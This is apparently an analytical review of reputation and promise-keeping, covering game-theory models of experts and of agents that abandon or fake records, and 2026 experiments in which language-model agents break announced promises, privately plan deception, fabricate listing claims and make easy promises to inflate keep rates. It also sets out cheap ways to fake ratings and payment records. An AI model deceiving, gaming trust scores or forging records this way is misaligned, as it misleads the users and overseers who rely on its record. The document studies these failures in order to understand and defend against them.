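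There is also only one type of user, and she never delegates a task just to find out how good the agent is. A user who planned ahead might first try an agent on a few low-stakes tasks, which would make failures harder to hide.

### Experts who want to look able

The strategic agent in the Confidence Game wants fees. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants only to look well informed, and who is therefore closer to an agent that maximises its score. The expert receives private information and makes a report. An evaluator later compares the report with what happened and judges how good the expert's information is.

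An expert who wants a reputation for accuracy can benefit from misreporting what they know. Suppose a weather forecaster's private reading is right 70% of the time, and it rains on 80% of days. After a reading of "dry", the chance of rain is still 63%. If the evaluator believes the forecaster is truthful, the forecaster therefore looks better on average by saying "rain" whatever the reading. Listeners then can't tell whether the chance of rain is 63% or 90%, as they could if the forecaster reported the reading truthfully.

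With two possible outcomes and two possible readings, the forecaster can be truthful in equilibrium only if the usual chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. Better readings widen that range. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that when readings vary continuously, full truthfulness is impossible except in specially balanced cases. In their main examples, the forecaster shades the report towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme forecast looks like the product of bad information.

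Experts can also exaggerate instead of being too cautious. They do this when they know how good they are and the evaluator expects them to state their true overall estimate, because better experts tend to hold more extreme views. An assessor therefore can't correct for the distortion simply by assuming that every expert is too cautious.

The working paper *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) finds that an expert concerned with reputation can credibly convey the direction of a belief but not its strength. Even when the expert can choose any words or numbers, the most informative equilibrium uses at most two messages. If this carried over to an agent that maximised its reputation, a promisee could learn something from "probably" or "probably not" but should ignore the difference between 80% and 95%.

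People follow the theory only loosely. *Looking into Crystal Balls* reports a laboratory experiment in which misreporting was common even where telling the truth could be an equilibrium. An earlier version of the paper reports that many people also told the truth when lying would have served them better. As the theory predicts, they were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the evaluator always sees the outcome, so the expert can protect its reputation only by choosing what to say. An agent in the Confidence Game can also get the user to refuse it, so that the user never sees how it would have done.

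### Honest advisers who avoid sounding biased

The honest agents in the Confidence Game tell the truth by assumption. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studies well-meaning advisers who also have a reputation to protect.

In one of his examples, an investor consults a financial adviser about a risky asset. A good adviser wants what the investor wants, while a bad one always recommends the asset, perhaps to get rid of surplus stock. The investor doesn't know which kind of adviser this is, but sees afterwards how the asset performed.

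Bad advisers recommend buying more often than good ones do, so in any equilibrium where advice is informative, a recommendation to buy makes the adviser look worse, even if the asset then does well. A good adviser with sound reasons to recommend the asset may therefore advise against it to keep the investor's trust for later decisions.

Even an adviser who cares only about good decisions benefits from that trust. Suppose the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and a good adviser's information is right 80% of the time. In the last round, when nobody has a reputation left to protect, good advisers tell the truth and bad ones always say "buy". An investor who thinks the adviser has a 50% chance of being good hears "buy" and raises their estimate of the chance that the asset does well from 50% to 60%. If they think the adviser has a 90% chance of being good, they raise it to about 75%.

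If good advisers care enough about those later rounds, what they say in the first round carries no information. The more they avoid saying "buy", the more suspicious the word becomes, until even bad advisers gain nothing by using it.

In Morris's model, concern for reputation makes bad advisers push the asset less, and the first round helps the investor tell good advisers from bad ones. Whether these benefits outweigh the damage to good advice depends on how much each party cares about the later rounds, so Morris doesn't conclude that the investor should always ignore an adviser's past.

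The same pressure could affect honest agents in the Confidence Game if they were free to misreport. When every strategic agent claims high confidence, a low report proves that an agent is honest. A well-meaning agent that wanted the user to trust it with more important work later might therefore describe an easy task as hard. The user would then do the task herself, even though the agent would probably have done it well.

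## Finding out when a good record will be spent, replaced or faked

Besides being careful about what it promises and reports, the agent can exploit its record directly. It can break a promise when the gain is worth more than its reputation, abandon a damaged record and start again under a new identity, or create other identities to vouch for it.

Only an agent that maximises its payoff has a reason to sacrifice a good record for a profitable betrayal. Both that agent and one that maximises its reputation may want to replace a record or fake one.

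### How much temptation a record can withstand

Most records leave out how tempting each promise was to break, so a borrower gets the same credit for repaying an easy loan as for repaying a harsh one. In *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010) ask how agents behave when promisees see only a count of their broken promises (black marks), without the circumstances.

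In their model an agent meets a new promisee every round, and the promisee decides whether to trust it.

| What happens | Promisee gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, and the agent keeps its promise | 1 | 1 |
| Trust, and the agent breaks its promise | −1 | 1 + *x* |

The temptation *x* changes from round to round. The agent sees it before acting, but the promisee never does. After each round, the agent stays in the market with probability *s*. All agents have the same morals and self-control, so they differ only in their black marks and the temptations they face.

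Let *v*(*b*) be everything that an agent with *b* black marks can expect to earn from now on. If it keeps its promise, it expects 1 + *s* × *v*(*b*). If it breaks the promise, it expects 1 + *x* + *s* × *v*(*b* + 1). Breaking is therefore better whenever

*x* > *s* × [*v*(*b*) − *v*(*b* + 1)]

The right-hand side is the agent's betrayal threshold. It equals the future income the agent would lose from one more bad mark on its record, multiplied by the probability that the agent will still be in the game.

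Suppose promisees never trust an agent with a black mark. Then *v*(1) is 0, and the threshold *t* is simply *s* × *v*(0). To find *v*(0), note that the agent can always keep its promise, and that breaking it adds *x* − *t* in the rounds when *x* is above *t*. So

*v*(0) = 1 + *s* × *v*(0) + average of (*x* − *t*), counting it as zero when *x* is below *t*

If temptations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, the average in the last term is (20 − *t*)²/40. With a survival probability of 0.9, *v*(0) equals *t*/0.9, and the equation becomes

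*t*/9 = 1 + (20 − *t*)²/40

The solution is *t* ≈ 14.9, since the equation's second root, near 30, is larger than any temptation the agent can face. The agent resists temptations smaller than 14.9 and gives in to larger ones, so it breaks its promise in about 26% of the rounds in which someone trusts it. Promisees still gain an average of about 0.49 from trusting it, because it keeps its word more than half the time.

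An agent in this example is trusted for about three rounds on average. Eventually, 77% of agents exploit their good record by breaking a promise, and the other 23% leave the market before doing so. The chance of betrayal in the next round is 26% whether an agent has a clean record of two rounds or twenty, so the longer record doesn't improve the forecast. To make a better one, a promisee needs to know how much the agent could gain by breaking this particular promise.

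The equations also allow for an assessor who makes mistakes. If the assessor misses one betrayal in ten, the betrayal rate in the example rises only from 26% to 28%. If the assessor instead records one kept promise in ten as a betrayal, the rate rises to 42%. False accusations do more harm here because an agent that may lose its good record even when it keeps its promises has less reason to protect it.

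### Why more black marks can mean fewer betrayals

Now let promisees forgive the first black mark and withdraw their trust at the second. Working backwards from the second mark gives:

| Black marks so far | Expected future earnings | Threshold | Chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 11.3 | 44% |
| One | 16.5 | 14.9 | 26% |

The agent with the worse record is safer to trust, because it would lose all of its expected earnings with one more black mark, whereas an agent with a clean record would lose less than half. Aperjis and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium where promisees either trust an agent fully or not at all. They compare it to tennis, where players hit the first serve hard and the second cautiously.

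Promisees can forgive only up to a limit. In this example, if they allowed a third chance, a newcomer would betray 54% of the time, so nobody would trust it to begin with. Up to that limit, agents always prefer the more forgiving rule, which here raises a newcomer's expected earnings from 16.5 to 29.1 but hardly changes promisees' average payoff. Aperjis and colleagues find that, with a survival probability of 0.95, promisees do best if they stop trusting an agent at its first black mark when temptations run up to 20, but at its third when they run up to 30.

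In this model, knowing how many promises an agent has made doesn't raise the maximum number of black marks promisees can allow. Judging agents by the share of promises they have kept would mean tolerating more black marks from those with longer records. But if promisees went above the maximum, one more failure would hurt an experienced agent so little that it would betray too often to be worth trusting.

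The usual advice to avoid people with bad records comes from models in which agents differ. Suppose half of all agents break 5% of their promises and the other half break 50%, regardless of their records. An agent that broke its only promise has a 46% chance of breaking the next one, while an agent that kept its only promise has a 21% chance. The promisee can therefore learn from a black mark what sort of agent this is. In the first model, the promisee can't learn this, because a black mark only changes what the agent has left to lose.

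Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) is an early model of the second sort, in which someone receives information from a sender who may be a friend or an enemy. According to Aperjis and colleagues, an enemy in this model is less likely to lie when it has a better reputation.

Real agents presumably differ in character and also respond to incentives, and the two effects are hard to separate. California jails people for life after a third felony conviction, so criminals with two convictions should be unusually careful. But they are also likely to be more prone to crime than average, and some have moved to other states. Aperjis and colleagues therefore doubt that reoffending rates can separate the effect of incentives from that of character. They expect their result to hold as long as agents don't differ much.

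### Records built on small promises

An agent that faces only small temptations will keep its promises whatever its character. According to Aperjis and colleagues, eBay's summary score counted a seller's bad ratings without showing the prices of the items. A seller could be honest about cheap goods for years and dishonest about one very expensive item.

Starting small can still benefit the person taking the risk. *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov and Giritligil, 2021) models a client who may hire the same agent for up to three rounds. In each round, one of two actions is right, and only the agent knows which. A good agent wants to take the right action. A bad agent always wants the same action, which is the wrong one about half the time. The client thinks the agent has only a 10% chance of being good, but sees after each round whether the agent chose the right action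 and can dismiss it.

In their experiment, the client gains a third of the round's stake if the agent acts correctly and loses two-thirds if it acts wrongly. A bad agent gains a third of the stake by doing what it prefers and loses two-thirds by doing the opposite. When its preference conflicts with the client's, behaving well therefore leaves it one full stake worse off. Good behaviour gets it hired again, and in the next round it can do what it prefers and gain a third of the new stake. If that is its only future gain, the new stake must be at least three times the old one for behaving well to be worthwhile.

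Theory makes these predictions for three of the four schedules in the experiment:

| Stakes in the three rounds | Bad agents that behave well in a first-round conflict | Client's estimate that such an agent is good | Client's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0% | 100% | −0.027 |
| 1 : 2 : 4 | 22% | 33% | 0.002 |
| 1 : 3 : 9 | 89% | 11% | 0.022 |

(The payoffs treat the combined stakes as 1. The fourth schedule was 1 : 4 : 16.)

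Tripling the stakes each round is best for the client because it gets good work out of bad agents. But since bad agents also do good work, seeing it in the first round raises the client's estimate that the agent is good only from 10% to 11%. With equal stakes, the same good work would prove that the agent was good, but the client would expect to lose money and so shouldn't hire anyone. Under the tripling schedule, 69% of the total stake is in the last round, when a bad agent has no reason left to behave. An agent that has behaved well in two conflicts by then still has only a one in three chance of being good.

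The experiment ran online with 20 participants for each schedule. Each played 15 three-round games, always with a new partner. Baghirov and Giritligil report that bad agents had stronger reasons to protect their reputations when the first stake was smaller, and that clients earned more under all three rising schedules than with equal stakes. Each schedule had only one session, so some of the difference may be due to who took part. The participants also knew the stakes in advance. A promisee who doesn't know them should be wary when an agent with many small successes suddenly offers a much larger promise.

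### Walking away from a record

Damage to an agent's record after a betrayal hurts the agent only if it has to keep using that record. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), the agent can instead take the money and come back under a new identity. The model has two state variables, both running from 0 to 1. The reputation level, *F*, measures how good the agent's ratings are. The maturity, *M*, measures how much evidence supports those ratings, with recent evidence counting for more. In the paper's numerical examples, the agent's volume of business is √(*F* × *M*), so a perfect rating with no history behind it brings no business.

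In every period the agent chooses between two courses:

- It can continue honestly. It then earns a fee on each unit of business and decides how much to spend on quality, which will improve its ratings.
- It can deviate, which means keeping part of the money that customers have entrusted to it. It then pays a reset cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

A better reputation makes both honesty and stealing more attractive, since more customers bring more fees and more to steal. The two are easiest to compare when reputation changes very slowly. In the baseline example, the fee is 6% of the business and the agent can steal 70%. If the agent values next period's income at 90% of today's, a permanent unit of business is worth 0.06/0.10 = 0.60 in fees. That is less than the 0.70 it could steal, so each step up in reputation makes stealing more tempting. If it values next period's income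 at 95%, the fees are worth 1.20 and a better reputation makes it more honest.

The reset cost then determines how large the agent's business has to be before it absconds. Gatta and colleagues give a formula for the slow-moving case. For the less patient agent it works out as follows, on a scale where the largest possible business is 1:

| Cost of starting again | The agent absconds when its business exceeds |
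|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 |

At a reset cost of 0.05, the agents that customers trust least are honest and the ones they trust most take the money and leave, so a higher rating is a sign of dishonesty.

Reputation is fixed in the formula, so a new identity never recovers. Gatta and colleagues compared the formula with the full model and found that they match closely when ratings and maturity move 0.1% of the way towards their new values each period. The match gets worse as that rate rises towards 20%.

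They also consider a stake, a deposit proportional to the agent's business, which the agent forfeits if it deviates. Suppose locking up the deposit costs the agent 3% of the deposit each period. At a reset cost of 0.05, a deposit of 5% of the business raises the point at which the agent absconds from 0.45 to 0.69, and a deposit of 10% stops it from absconding at all.

But deposits make honest work less profitable. A larger deposit never makes an agent that always stays honest spend more on quality, and may make it spend less. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can even increase the temptation to deviate for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-moving case, this never makes an honest agent deviate, because the model assumes that the deposit can't cost more than the fees bring in. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens if it does.

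Being forced to take a new identity punishes an agent that has a good record to lose. In the full model, agents generally have more reason to deviate when they can keep their old names and part of their standing. Under the smoothed score, agents with long records keep most of their standing after a betrayal, because a single one barely lowers their score.

An agent with a bad record can escape it by taking a new identity. A score-maximiser also has a reason to do this if it cares about the score of whichever identity it is using. If it has kept 2 promises out of 10, its smoothed score is 0.25, and a new identity would double that to 0.5.

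Patient score-maximisers will also throw away quite good records. Suppose an agent has kept 99 promises out of 100 and can find as many promises as it likes that it is certain to keep. A new identity lowers its score at first but permanently removes the one failure. After 99 more promises, the old record would score 199/201, or 0.99005, and a new one would score 100/101, or 0.99010. In general, with *f* failures in *n* promises, starting again leads to a higher score if the agent expects to make more than *n*/*f* − 2 further promises. The gain is tiny, but a score-maximiser with free identities would still take it. A spotless record of moderate length may therefore belong to an agent that has discarded a longer one.

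### One seller with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which replacing identities is routine. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, with language models playing both roles. One dishonest operator controlled some of the sellers. All of its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better and wrote each listing in a different style. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, and the going price for a mint-condition car was at least $42,500.

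Buyers rated the sellers they had bought from, and a seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the reputation of one of the operator's identities fell below 0.3, the simulation replaced that identity with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8. Because the simulation did this automatically, the experiment shows how well buyers cope with the tactic but not whether a model would come up with it.

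The buyers coped fairly well. The operator took less than 5% of revenue when three of the twelve sellers were dishonest identities, and between 10% and 17% when nine were, depending on which of three models did the buying. The buyers did so partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten per round to six.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while dishonest sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers could have avoided most of the fraud by insisting on a very high reputation, but Karten and colleagues found that the models didn't use the gap systematically. In a test with six dishonest identities, telling buyers to check each listing's price and reputation against its description cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30%. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

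The ratings in this market at least came from real customers. The operator could have done much better by rating itself.

### Making up the customers

A fake counterparty is an identity that the agent controls and uses to record kept promises to itself. It improves the score in the same way as padding a record with trivial promises, but the agent doesn't have to find anyone who wants the promises.

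How often this happens depends on what it costs. The best measurements come from ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and users can post public ratings of it.

The study by Xiong and colleagues, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), traced each reviewer's account back to whoever first put money into it, and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, summarise the results for three blockchains:

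| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as part of a possible coordinated campaign | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical fee for posting one top rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money suggests that the ratings are false but doesn't prove it, since one company might fund the accounts of several agents that all write honest reviews. The second row also varies widely between blockchains. On Ethereum, most rated agents have at least some support from reviewers who weren't flagged, while on Base most have none.

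The low fees are harder to dismiss, because on each blockchain a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above 90, which the study took as a typical threshold for trust. One rating can do this because ratings are scarce. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than 4,000 in total, although more than 550,000 AI agents had registered in blockchain markets by October 2026. More than 98% of the ratings came with neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader usually can't check that any work took place. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the standard's defence against agents reviewing themselves is easy to get round.

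At these prices almost any agent can afford a good record. An agent that has kept 3 promises out of 6 has a smoothed score of 0.50. If each rating counts as one promise, a hundred fake successes raise the score to 104/108, or 0.96, and cost $5.50 in fees on Ethereum or 27 cents on Base.

A payoff-maximiser will fake its record only while the extra business is worth more than the fees. Aperjis and colleagues mention earlier work showing that fake transactions are unprofitable if they cost enough relative to the premium that a better reputation earns. A score-maximiser has at least as much reason to fake and doesn't weigh the fees against the extra business, so it stops only when it runs out of money or somebody prevents it.

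### What it costs to fake a payment record

Ramji and colleagues tested whether payments, which require somebody to hand over money, are better evidence than ratings. They used records from x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The records cover 66.1 million payments over 157 days in 2026. The payments total only $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

An agent that moves money between two of its own accounts keeps the money and loses only the network fee, which averaged 1.7 cents. If it pays someone else, it loses the money as well. How well a rating resists fake counterparties therefore depends on whether the agent has to pay outsiders to raise it.

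Ramji and colleagues compared several methods of recommending new providers to a buyer. Some methods use "co-users", other buyers who have paid at least one of the same providers. They measured accuracy by how often each method's top recommendation was the next new provider the buyer paid. They then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to get a worthless provider recommended to all 813 buyers in the test.

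| How the method ranks a provider | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Amount co-users spent on it | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users who paid it | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin's strongest rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Ranking providers by their number of buyers protects only first place well. An attacker would need 12.8 million fake payments to overtake the leader, but a place in the top five costs only $7,350. A single fake buyer can defeat a ranking based on co-users' spending. It makes a tiny payment to a provider that the real buyer uses, which qualifies it as a co-user, and then pays the attacker's own provider any amount.

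Anduin rates a new provider by following a chain of payments that links the buyer to a provider it already uses, that provider to a co-user, and the co-user to the new provider. The smallest payment in the chain limits how much trust can pass along it. A fake co-user can pay the attacker any amount, but those payments count only if it also pays a genuine provider, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can never exceed the amount it has paid to outsiders, however many identities it creates.

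The paper emphasises that first place with every buyer costs 20% of everything those buyers had spent, a total of $41,331. Less ambitious attacks are much cheaper. A place in the top ten costs 2.8%, and first place with the single largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291, or $1.86 when the ranking counts co-users. The accuracy test shows that the rating predicts where buyers will spend next. That is useful, but it has little to do with promises, because a popular provider can still deliver late.

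Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit how much victims can lose to fake records. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of agents linking the two parties has enough unused trust to cover it. The payment ties up that trust until the buyer reports on the service, and a bad report uses it up permanently. Suppose honest agents extend 10 units of trust over each of two links to a group of accounts that one attacker controls. Even if the attacker creates thousands more accounts that extend each other unlimited trust, honest agents never have more than 20 units at risk with the group.

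Approving a common payment this way costs 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for large purchases but several times the median x402 payment.

Anduin's guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any provider the buyer already uses. An attacker can break this assumption by serving the buyer honestly for a while. The attacker's fake co-users can then pay that honest service instead of an outsider's, so the attacker gets the money back, less the fees. A patient payoff-maximiser could build one real record cheaply and use it to make many fake ones believable.

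## Testing language-model agents in promise games

Very different agents can have the same record of kept and broken promises. An agent may keep a promise because it is skilled or because the promise was easy, and may break one because it planned to deceive, changed its mind or miscalculated. Observers of airlines and freelancers mostly have to guess the reason. Language models are easier to study because an experimenter can ask a model for its plan in private, fix what it can deliver and tell it what to maximise.

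A good test distinguishes what the agent privately plans, what it promises, what it does and what it is rewarded for. The plan shows whether an agent that broke a promise was deceptive or changed its mind. The agent has to choose its own promises, or the test can't detect whether it favours easy ones. The reward matters because an agent rewarded for sales has reason to promise too much, while an agent rewarded for reputation has reason to promise too little.

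Four studies from 2026 each cover part of this.

### When the experimenters write the promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six standard games, each played once. In one game, three people fish from a lake and may catch up to five fish each. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The researchers told the model what it had supposedly announced (two fish, say) and what the others had announced, instructed it to maximise its own payout, and asked how many fish it would actually catch. They worked through the possible announcements for groups of three, four and five, asked each model about each case five times, and used its most common answer.

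On average, the models went against their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and group size made little difference.

Shi and colleagues sort broken promises by who gains, assuming that everyone else does as they announced:

| Category | Agent's payoff | Group's result | Example | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
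| Win-win | Rises | No worse | Announces 2 fish, catches 1 and saves the lake | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | Announces a gift of 5 tokens to a shared pool and gives none | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't rise | Better | Announces 2 fish, catches none and saves the lake | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't rise | No better | Announces 2 fish, catches 5 and ruins the lake | 19.3% |

The paper works through a win-win example in which the model has announced that it will catch two fish and the other two players have announced four each, for a total of ten. If everyone keeps their word, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and the model earns one. Everyone should want the model to break its promise, but an assessor who records only "kept" or "broken" would count this against it.

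A model that ignored its assigned announcement when choosing an action would contradict it 66.7% of the time on average. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and the researchers assigned each action equally often, so such a model would contradict its announcement half the time in the two-action games and five times out of six in the six-action games. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size. The average for all nine models was 56.6%, ten points below this baseline, so the announcements seem to have influenced the models' choices, though not much.

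The models' own explanations support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the brief reasoning that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. About half of these explanations, and 83% of GPT-5-mini's, never mentioned the announcement. At the other extreme, Qwen3-235B openly described the deviation or reasoned about it strategically in 40% of its explanations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 34%. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the promise-breaking was unreflective pursuit of payoff.

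That is plausible, but the explanations are imperfect evidence. In one published example, the model argues that it should catch no fish, as it had announced, and the recorded action is five. (The recorded action was the most common of five answers, so the explanation may belong to one of the others.)

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They suggest that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That doesn't follow, because a model that writes its own announcement can keep it by announcing what it already intends to do.

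### When the agents write their own

In *When Agents Lie*, the agents wrote their own announcements. They played ten rounds in groups of five. After each round, they saw everyone's announcements, actions and earnings, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The prompts told them to maximise their payout.

Three models took part: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In groups made up of a single model, they broke their announcements at these rates:

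| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners split a restaurant bill equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| A bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Players fish from a shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Someone must volunteer or everyone may suffer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Players give tokens to a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| The least effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

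A model's honesty depended on the game. Llama was the most reliable of the three models in the lake game and the least reliable in the bar game. A reputation earned in one game would therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in another. The paper gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but those two figures come from different models.

In about 79% of the broken announcements across the single-model groups, the agent's private plan had already differed from what it announced. Where models broke their word most often, the figure was close to 100%. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, at 4.5%, where the agents mostly seem to have changed their minds after hearing the others.

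The prompts may have encouraged this pattern. They asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which hints that the two might differ, and later prompts quoted the plan back to the agent. The paper also warns that a written plan is model output too and may not reflect what drives the model's choice.

#### Honesty without cooperation

In several games, the agents became more honest in later rounds. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, then settled between 12% and 28%. In the token game, the share of announcements that GPT-5.2 broke fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's share fell from 100% to 8%.

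But the agents could become honest either by keeping the promises they had been making or by changing their promises to match how they already acted. Their payoffs show which they did. In the token game, each player starts with five tokens, and the pool multiplies contributions by 1.5 before sharing them out, so the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. In the last round, Claude's agents had an average payoff of 6.07, so they gave about 2.1 tokens each. GPT-5.2's agents had an average payoff of 5.03, so they gave about 0.06 tokens each.

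In that round, the Claude agents kept 92% of their announcements and the GPT-5.2 agents kept 95%, so ranking them by the share kept would put them about equal, with GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. But the Claude agents were giving away two-fifths of their tokens and the GPT-5.2 agents almost none. "I will give nothing" is the easiest promise in the game to keep. Nobody had offered the GPT-5.2 agents a reward for keeping their word, so they came to make easy promises while pursuing something else.

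Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents did something similar in the restaurant game. In the first round, about nine in ten announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, the paper reports, all of them announced and ordered the expensive dish. Their ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although each agent still earned 2.00 per round. The appendix suggests that deception lasted longer in at least one arrangement. When one Claude agent announced before four GPT-5.2 agents, deception averaged 44% for Claude and 66% for the others over the ten rounds, which is too high for it to have stopped by the fourth.

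#### A broken promise that helps everyone

Llama did the reverse in the restaurant game. The expensive dish gives a diner $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and the cheap dish gives $5 and costs $2. Because five diners split the bill equally, a diner who switches to the expensive dish pays $1.20 more and gets $5 more enjoyment. Each diner gains by ordering it, but if all five do, they earn $2 each instead of the $3 they would earn if they all ordered the cheap dish.

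The five Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, almost every time. It is unclear why. They earned nearly the maximum that the group could share equally:

| Group of five | Usual announcement | Usual order | Announcements kept | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, from the second round | Expensive | Expensive | 81% | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 3% | $2.00 |
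| Llama | Expensive | Cheap | 2% | $2.99 |

Scoring the agents by the share of promises they kept puts Claude far ahead and doesn't separate GPT-5.2 from Llama, although GPT-5.2 broke its word at the other diners' expense and Llama did so in their favour. The score measures only whether the order matched the announcement, not who gained from the difference. The Llama agents also overlooked who gained when they judged each other. They gave their fellow diners an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 meant someone who would definitely defect or lie, even though those diners were keeping the bill down round after round.

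An assessor could try to correct this by treating an announcement as the most the diner will add to the bill. A Llama agent that announces $8 and spends $2 has then kept its promise. But nothing on the menu is above $8, so a diner who announces $8 cannot break the promise. An agent maximising its score would announce the $8 dish every time and order any dish.

Announcements can also mislead the agents that hear them. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned $0.02 per round, against $2.62 for the others. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82, against $2.37. The paper's explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. This may be right, but the gap depends on the mix of agents. In a group of two Llama and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned $2.85 more than the others, according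 to the appendix, and the explanation doesn't obviously account for that.

### Sellers who lose stars for lying

Neither of these experiments had a published score with consequences. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests one in a simulated online market, where language models write product listings and compete for buyers. Each seller sees its rivals' listings and some of its own product's real features, and may add further claims. The researchers know every product's true features and count an added claim as fabricated if the product lacks the claimed feature. The platform sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers make by mistake.

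Telling the sellers to be honest didn't help much. Under pressure to win sales, they still fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added, depending on the model and the type of pressure.

The platform gives each seller a reputation *r* between 0 and 1 and shows it to the seller as a star rating. A higher reputation brings more sales. After each round, the reputation recovers part of the way towards 1 and then falls by

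penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate, *τ* is the rate the platform forgives, and *c* sets the overall severity. The term *λ* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. Yang and colleagues used a *τ* of about 0.075 and a *λ* of about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 7% of its buyers therefore loses nothing. If complaints rise to 17.5%, a seller with no reputation loses 0.1*c*, and a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*.

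Trusted sellers face a larger penalty to make up for missing complaints, since buyers are assumed to check their claims less and so complain less often when misled. The size of this effect is an assumption because a platform that can't see who was misled can't measure it from complaints alone.

The forgiven margin protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. These sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the beta reputation system (the method behind the smoothed score) and 91% under a flat penalty.

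#### Does the penalty make sellers honest?

A seller might stop lying because lying loses it sales, or because something in the prompt has made it cautious. To distinguish these causes, Yang and colleagues included sellers whose reputation could not fall. If the reputation penalty restrains sellers, these sellers should keep lying while the others stop.

The experiment also used a short note with a request to watch reputation and sales and reconsider anything that might have hurt them. The note didn't mention honesty. The program inserted it only after a seller's reputation had fallen, so protected sellers never saw it. As a further check, some sellers received a bland note of the same length at the same moments.

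| Can reputation fall? | Note | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Bland | Almost none |
| Yes | Bland | Almost none |
| Yes | About reputation and sales | Large fall |

When the note stayed in the prompt after it first appeared, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most (Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B), compared with protected sellers who got the bland note. The reductions were 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the note disappeared when reputation recovered, the lying came back.

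Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. The third row of the table does not fit that interpretation well, because those sellers kept fabricating after they lost reputation and sales. The penalty worked only when a note told the seller to think about it. The comparison also lacks protected sellers who received the same note at the same moments. The paper mentions that showing the note in every round made sellers more honest even when lying carried no penalty, so the wording itself seems to have some effect. The safest conclusion is that these models responded to a loss when a prompt drew their attention to it.

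Stating the rule in advance wasn't enough either. In another version, the prompt said in every round that fabrication would hurt reputation and that a lower reputation would hurt sales. In 27% to 69% of rounds, depending on the model, sellers facing the penalty said they ought to correct themselves, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%. With the note that followed an actual fall in reputation, the rate dropped to between 6% and 31%. The sellers could evidently repeat the incentive without acting on it, so asking agents how they would respond to a score may make it look more effective than it is.

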